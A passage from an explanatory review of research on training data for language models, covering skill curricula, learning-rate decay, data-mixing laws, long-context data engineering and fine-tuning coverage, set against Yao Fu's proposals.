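*Skill-it! A data-driven skills framework for understanding and training language models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for teaching prerequisite skills first. In the paper, one skill is a prerequisite for another if a model trained on an even mix of the two needs no more data to learn the second than a model trained on the second alone. A model has learned a skill when it reaches a set loss on it, so the definition compares two values of T_k.

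In puzzles where each variable depends on the one before, such as "r is 1, y is not r, b is not y", a model trained on the first three links together reached the target loss on the third in 35.9 per cent fewer steps than one trained only on the third. In three-digit addition, training on the tens digit as well cut the steps needed to learn the ones digit by 32 per cent, even though a person doesn't need the tens digit to work out the ones.

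In both tests the model practised the skills side by side, so the savings came from the mixture, not the order. Chen and colleagues also designed an algorithm that shifts the mixture during training towards skills the model has not yet learned and their prerequisites. They used the resulting mixture to continue pretraining a 3-billion-parameter model. After 1 billion tokens, it scored higher on benchmarks than a model trained on 3 billion tokens sampled evenly from all sources. But the method needs a good list of skills. When they grouped a set of instructions by type, using those groups gave almost no improvement over random sampling.

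A whole corpus can be sorted from easy to hard without a list of skills. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, using measures of difficulty such as the variety of words in a text. In the more successful settings, models needed 18 to 45 per cent fewer steps to match or nearly match the best score of a model trained on shuffled data. The advantage usually narrowed towards the end when the whole run was sorted. It lasted better when the sorted data was a warm-up before shuffled data, with a final gain of up to 3.5 per cent.

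Part of this speed came from which texts the models had seen. A model partway through a sorted run has seen only the easier texts, which may be better training material. To check this, Zhang and colleagues shuffled the texts that some models had seen before reaching their best scores and trained new models on them. The new models beat the ordinary baseline but did not match the sorted runs, so order also had some effect of its own.

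They also kept the learning rate constant, which probably made the curriculum look more effective than it would in ordinary training. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the parameters, and most developers lower it towards the end of training. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, studied how lowering the rate affects a curriculum that saves the best data for last. In their standard schedule, the rate fell from 0.003 to 0.00001, so the final documents moved the parameters roughly one three-hundredth as much as they would have at the peak rate.

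With a constant learning rate, their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a clearly lower validation loss on data sorted from worst to best than on shuffled data. Most of this advantage disappeared with the usual falling rate. They recovered it by lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak and averaging the last few checkpoints, which smooths out noise without making the updates smaller. Together, these changes raised the average benchmark score by 1.64 per cent over shuffled data with standard decay. The objection applies less to Zhang and colleagues' warm-up, because its special ordering comes at the start, when the learning rate is still high.

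Other evidence suggests that sorting matters less as models grow. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, sorted a fixed set of texts by three linguistic measures and trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 300 billion tokens. Models went through the same phases of learning whatever order the texts came in, and differed mainly in how long they spent in each phase. Sorted data made training more stable in the smallest models, but the difference had narrowed once models reached 410 million parameters. Sorting also changed the mixture over time. For instance, sorting by word frequency put more programming sites early and more general web pages late, so Elgaar and Amiri do not attribute the effects to linguistic difficulty alone.

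All these methods assume that people can tell which material a model needs first, but an experiment on arithmetic gives reason to doubt this. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits. People start with the ones digits because carries move left. The models learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the ones digit last, even when the answers were written with their digits reversed.

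The reason seems to be that some patterns are visible earlier than others. A large first digit in one of the numbers makes a large total more likely, so a model can learn that link at once, whereas the last digit of one number alone gives no information about the last digit of the total. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one, the model failed to learn the lower digits even after 400,000 steps. A curriculum that began with the ones digit, as a school would, might therefore leave out the higher digits this model needs to start learning. Larger models learned the digits in the same order, and written working did not reliably change it.

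This experiment also limits what we can conclude about format. Reversing the answers slowed learning here but sped it up for Lee and colleagues, whose model had almost the same design. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues used four numbers instead of two and a million training examples instead of a few thousand, and either difference could explain the opposite results.

The clearest evidence that order itself matters comes from *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, a study that put the same material at different points in training. Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) gave small language models a warm-up on an artificial task before any ordinary text. The models had to track items added to and removed from the top of a stack, then list what remained. The warm-up took about 1 per cent of the training tokens.

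After ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, these models did better on questions that require several dependent steps, by up to 3.9 points on one benchmark. They also learned to follow longer chains much sooner on an artificial test. The same stack exercises helped far less when the researchers spread them through the ordinary text, and not at all when they came after it. With the warm-up, the loss on ordinary text was about the same and sometimes slightly worse. Judging the data by loss alone would therefore have missed the benefit, which supports Fu's proposal to measure skills separately. The benefit also depended on the exercise. When Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, where the oldest item leaves first, the models did worse on the questions than with no warm-up.

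### Choosing all three together

Pursuing Fu's objective would take the fewest training runs if one found the best mixture, format and order separately and then combined them. With ten mixtures, four formats and five orders, that takes about 19 runs, while trying every combination takes 200. But this works only if the best setting of one choice doesn't depend on the others, and it often does depend on them. For example, Gu and colleagues' compact rewrites lowered the share of biographies that a model needed, so the best mixture depends on the format.

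The training algorithm belongs in the search as well, although Fu's pretraining objective covers only the data. Luo and colleagues report these average benchmark scores:

| | Shuffled data | Best data last |
|---|---|---|
| Standard falling learning rate | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant rate, averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Starting from the top left, either change alone lowers the score, while making both raises it. The differences are small, but a developer who tested one change at a time would have rejected both.

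Thresholds make the search harder still. Suppose every run that fails to acquire a skill ranks last. Mixtures in which Gu and colleagues' biographies make up 10 or 20 per cent of the data would then get the same bad score for recalling them, and the results wouldn't show that 40 per cent would work. Pilot runs on small models can mislead in the same way, because a mixture that teaches a small model nothing may suit a large one. The safest test is then a run at close to full size, but predictable scaling is meant to avoid that expense.

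## How was the essay received, and what became of its programme?

In February 2023 a reader posted *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability*, which summarize the main conclusions of the 2022 essay on GPT's abilities. The notes also list the questions the essay leaves open, starting with how GPT-3.5 learned to reason. The reader adds in a footnote that some of the essay's ideas about how abilities arise "are not proved".

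Yang's *Tracing Emergent Abilities of Language Models*, a set of University of Chicago slides drawn mostly from Fu's blog, gives the same reasons why code might help a model to reason. Yang states them more firmly than the essay did and leaves out its warning that the evidence was correlational. The essay had also described how hard it is to correct a model's mistaken belief during a conversation. Yang connects this weakness with other researchers' finding that models can still do a task correctly when the examples in the prompt are arbitrary.

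There is much less public record of the 2023 essay's reception. A search for its exact title found no page that cites or discusses it, but such a search misses most social media posts, so it is a poor measure of how many people read the essay. No Part 2 on fine-tuning turned up either.

### Fu's recipe for long texts

Fu's next large project on data, after the study of critical data size, had a narrower goal than the essay. In *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context*, Fu, Panda and colleagues (2024) wanted an open model to find information anywhere in a text of 128,000 tokens. They measured this with the Needle-in-a-Haystack test, which hides one sentence in a long document and asks the model to repeat it. They took Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which had been trained on passages of about 4,000 tokens, and continued pretraining them on longer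 ones.

Long documents come mainly from certain sources, especially books and code, so adding more of them usually also changes the mix of sources. Fu and colleagues kept each source's share of the text fixed and, within each source, raised the proportion of sequences longer than 4,000 tokens from about 30 to about 70 per cent. They trained the models on 5 billion tokens, whereas earlier work had used 400 billion or more. Training the smaller model took five days on eight graphics processors.

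The smaller model scored 88.0 on the sentence-finding test and the larger one 90.0, compared with 87.1 for GPT-4 Turbo and 70.0 for LongLoRA, the best of the earlier open models in the comparison. On the harder task of answering questions about the plots of whole books, the two new models scored 27.4 and 31.1, below GPT-4 Turbo's 37.4.

Other mixtures lowered the loss on one kind of text but raised it on another. Extra books lowered the loss on short passages from books by 0.175 but raised the loss on code by 0.029. Extra code lowered the loss on code by 0.023 but raised the loss on books by 0.030. When each source's share stayed fixed, the loss rose by no more than 0.01 on any source.

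One comparison supports Fu's doubts about loss as a measure. A model trained on the original data, without the extra long sequences, reached nearly the same validation loss as the model trained with them but was much worse at finding the hidden sentence. Within a single run, however, loss and retrieval improved together. Both results fit the earlier finding by Du and colleagues that models trained on the same corpus had equal skill when their loss was equal.

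Fu and colleagues also tested the smaller model after different amounts of training. After 500 million to 1 billion tokens, it did fairly well on texts of up to 80,000 tokens, the length it trained on, but not on longer ones. After 5 billion it handled longer texts too, and by 10 billion that ability had begun to decline. This is close to measuring the time to acquire a skill, T_k, in tokens instead of steps, but T_k records only the first success, so it would miss the later decline. Fu and colleagues also compared the datasets by their results after training, so we don't know whether the original data would have produced the same skill more slowly.

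Because so little data was needed, they inferred that the models had learned to retrieve information mostly during their original pretraining, and that the new data only unlocked this ability. Fu, Peng and Khot had made the same inference about instruction tuning in 2022, and it is equally indirect in both cases.

### Fu's later theory

In December 2024, Fu published three hypotheses about how language models reason. He treats a problem as a graph of connected steps. In his example, John has three 150-gram apples and gives half to Mary, who already has two 200-gram apples. To find the total weight of Mary's apples, a model has to work out 1.5 × 150 = 225 and 2 × 200 = 400, then add them to get 625 grams.

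Fu proposes that a model contains memorisation circuits and reasoning circuits, and that a reasoning circuit has the same structure as the part of the problem it solves. He also proposes that a single pass through the network can handle a graph of about 10 to 100 nodes and edges. He therefore thinks a well-trained model with fewer than 10 billion active parameters should be able to do most of the reasoning in known human knowledge.

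Fu admits that he lacks concrete evidence for the hypotheses, but thinks controlled experiments could test them without much computing power. The first hypothesis complicates the 2023 essay's account of a model moving from memorisation to generalisation, because a model with circuits for each could do both at once. In November 2025 Fu turned to models that interpret images. He still treats text modelling as compression, as he did in 2023, but describes image understanding as the transmission of information through language.

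### Forecasting the loss of a mixture

Other researchers have built part of what Fu called predictable scaling. Ye and colleagues looked for a function that gives a model's loss on each kind of text from the mixture it trained on. For a fixed model size and length of training, they settled on

Lᵢ(r) = cᵢ + aᵢ exp(Σⱼ bᵢⱼ rⱼ),

where rⱼ is the share of source j in the training data and Lᵢ is the loss on text of kind i. The constant cᵢ is the part of the loss that no change of mixture can remove. A negative bᵢⱼ means that data from source j helps with text of kind i. They rejected a power law because it would make the loss infinite when a source's share is zero. In practice the loss stays moderate, since a model learns something about each kind of text from the others.

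An invented example with two sources, code and prose, shows how the method works. Suppose a developer trains three models and gets the losses in the first three rows:

| Share of code | Loss on code | Loss on prose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.736 | 3.348 | 2.542 |
| 50 per cent | 1.164 | 3.820 | 2.492 |
| 80 per cent | 1.037 | 4.456 | 2.746 |
| 37 per cent (predicted) | 1.314 | 3.598 | 2.456 |

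The loss on code falls by 0.572 between the first two rows and by 0.127 between the next two, about 4.5 times less. An exponential curve shrinks by the same factor over equal distances, so e^(0.3b) = 1/4.5 and b is about −5. The other constants follow from the losses in the table. If r is the share of code, the fitted curves are

L_code = 1 + 2e^(−5r) and L_prose = 2 + 1.104e^r.

Their average is lowest at r = 0.37, a mixture the developer has not tried. Real measurements contain noise, so a developer needs more runs than this. In a test with code, books and web pages, Ye and colleagues fitted the function to 24 mixtures and predicted the losses for eight others. The average error was about 0.037 on code and below 0.01 on books and web pages.

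Fitting the function with full-sized models would take too much compute, so Ye and colleagues combined it with two ordinary scaling laws. They trained models of four sizes, from 70 to 410 million parameters, on 20 mixtures for 30,000 steps each. For each mixture, they extrapolated the loss curves to 100,000 steps, then used the results from the four sizes to estimate the loss of a model with a billion parameters. Finally, they fitted the mixing function to these estimates and searched for the best mixture.

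They then trained the billion-parameter model on that mixture. After 73 per cent of the steps, it matched the final performance of a model trained on the default mixture. They estimated that the default model would need 48 per cent more steps to match the new model's final performance. They predicted losses that were somewhat too low, and they warn that errors can build up when one law feeds into another.

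This method could also forecast speed, in Fu's sense of a steeper learning curve, because it predicts the loss at later steps. One could solve the predicted curve for the step at which a mixture reaches a given loss. To forecast T_k, one would also need to know the loss at which the skill appears, and that loss can change with the corpus.

### Choosing mixtures with small trial models

Developers could avoid much of this work if the best mixture for a small model were also the best for a large one. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that RegMix, another forecasting method, relies on mixtures keeping roughly the same ranking at both scales. Ye and colleagues found that the ranking changes with model size. When they ranked 20 mixtures using models of different sizes, the longest sequence that stayed in the same order contained only 10.

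Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, tested small trial models while preparing the data for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained small models and billion-parameter models on the same data mixtures and compared how the two sizes ranked them. Rankings from trial models with at least 15 million parameters had a correlation above 0.89 with those from the large models, while rankings from million-parameter models reached only 0.73. Many closely matched mixtures can still change rank at a correlation of 0.89, so this result is compatible with the shifts that Ye and colleagues saw. Small models can separate good mixtures from bad ones, but they are less reliable for picking the best.

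Chen and colleagues scored each model on 52 sets of questions in mathematics, code and common sense. They measured bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a correct four-byte answer a probability of 1/16 scores four bits in total, or one bit per byte. They recommend at least 3(m + 1) trial runs for m sources, or 75 runs for the 24 topics in their web text.

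With that many runs, an adapted version of Ye and colleagues' function gave the most accurate forecasts. Fitting a separate function to each task worked better than fitting one to the average. The resulting billion-parameter model scored 0.765 bits per byte with separate functions and 0.774 with a single one, where lower is better. The gain is small, but it supports Fu's view that developers should look at skills separately.

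Chen and colleagues got a better large model when they penalised mixtures for moving far from the natural proportions of the data than when they used the mixture with the best forecast. They attribute this to noise in the fitted functions and in the step from small models to large ones. An optimiser that searches many mixtures is likely to pick one whose forecast is too favourable, even if the forecasts are accurate on average.

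Fu's pretraining objective also leaves out how much data is available. If code makes up 5 per cent of the available text but 40 per cent of an equally large training run, the model sees each piece of code eight times. Too much repetition harms performance, so Chen and colleagues limited how often any source could repeat. In a talk published by Snorkel AI, a data company, Mayee Chen said that the recommended share of web text on software development rose from under 10 per cent with a strict limit to about 35 per cent without one.

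Developers also add, split or rewrite data sources while preparing a model. Chen and colleagues simulated five rounds of such changes and kept the old proportions among the unchanged sources. This preserved 95 per cent of the gain from recalculating the whole mixture each time, with 74 per cent fewer trial runs. A billion-parameter model trained on their best mixture needed a third of the steps to match the final performance of one trained on the natural proportions.

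That saving concerns speed, but the forecasts behind the mixture were of scores at the end of trial runs, not of when a model will acquire a skill. Bits per byte can also improve long before a model gives correct answers. If the probability of the right answer rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, the penalty falls by two thirds, but the model will still usually be wrong. A smooth function can also miss a threshold like the one Gu and colleagues found.

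Researchers still disagree about the best function for a mixing law. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, found that existing methods set the parameters of their mixing laws inaccurately, and proposed re-estimating them throughout training and adjusting the mixture to match. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a new law that yielded better mixtures than Ye and colleagues' function in all four settings tested. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) includes model size in its law, because Ye and colleagues' function needs extra trial runs to extend to larger models.

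The best mixture also depends on which kinds of text the developer wants the model to predict well. *Chameleon* (2025) compares Ye and colleagues' published mixture with one from a method that needs less compute. Ye and colleagues' mixture gave better predictions on scientific papers and code but worse ones on books and web pages. The comparison is not a fair test of the two methods, because Ye and colleagues had tuned their mixture for a different corpus from the one used in the test.

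All these laws are curves fitted to results, and they don't explain why a model learns more from one mixture than another. *Let's Develop Data Probes to Fundamentally Understand How Data Affects LLM Performance*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the field still lacks a principled way to understand how features of the data affect a model's behaviour. It proposes experiments with artificial sequences whose statistical properties are known in advance. Fu had asked for this kind of theory. His third objective also included fine-tuning data and human ratings, which neither Ye and colleagues' forecasts nor those in *Olmix* cover.

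### Coverage in fine-tuning

Fu's objective for fine-tuning was the smallest set of requests and responses that covers as much as possible of what users prefer. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) measure one kind of coverage in *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*. They used a language model to place a pool of 2 million instructions with responses on a two-dimensional map, where similar instructions lie close together, and divided the map into a grid of 500 by 500 cells. The coverage of a dataset is the number of cells that contain more than one of its instructions.

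They also measured depth, meaning how much a model can learn from an example. They estimated it by taking the drop in loss on the response after some initial fine-tuning, dividing by the response's length, and multiplying by the number of skills the example requires. Creative writing tends to score higher than mathematics on this scale, so they ranked each example only against others in the same part of the map. This let them vary depth and coverage separately.

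Wu and colleagues drew 36 datasets of 20,000 instructions and fine-tuned a model on each. Greater depth and wider coverage were each associated with lower loss on held-out instructions, and together they explained over 70 per cent of its variation. Because every dataset was the same size, the experiment avoids the conflict in Fu's objective between minimising dataset size and maximising coverage. It also suggests that his objective lacks a term for depth, since two datasets with equal coverage can give different results.

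The study is weaker evidence about user preferences. Wu and colleagues took the held-out instructions at random from the same pool. They widened coverage by starting with the most crowded parts of the map and adding less crowded ones, so a dataset with wider coverage contained more of the kinds of request in the test. Real users may ask for a different range of things. The loss also measures how well a model predicts the reference responses, and people might prefer other answers to the same requests.
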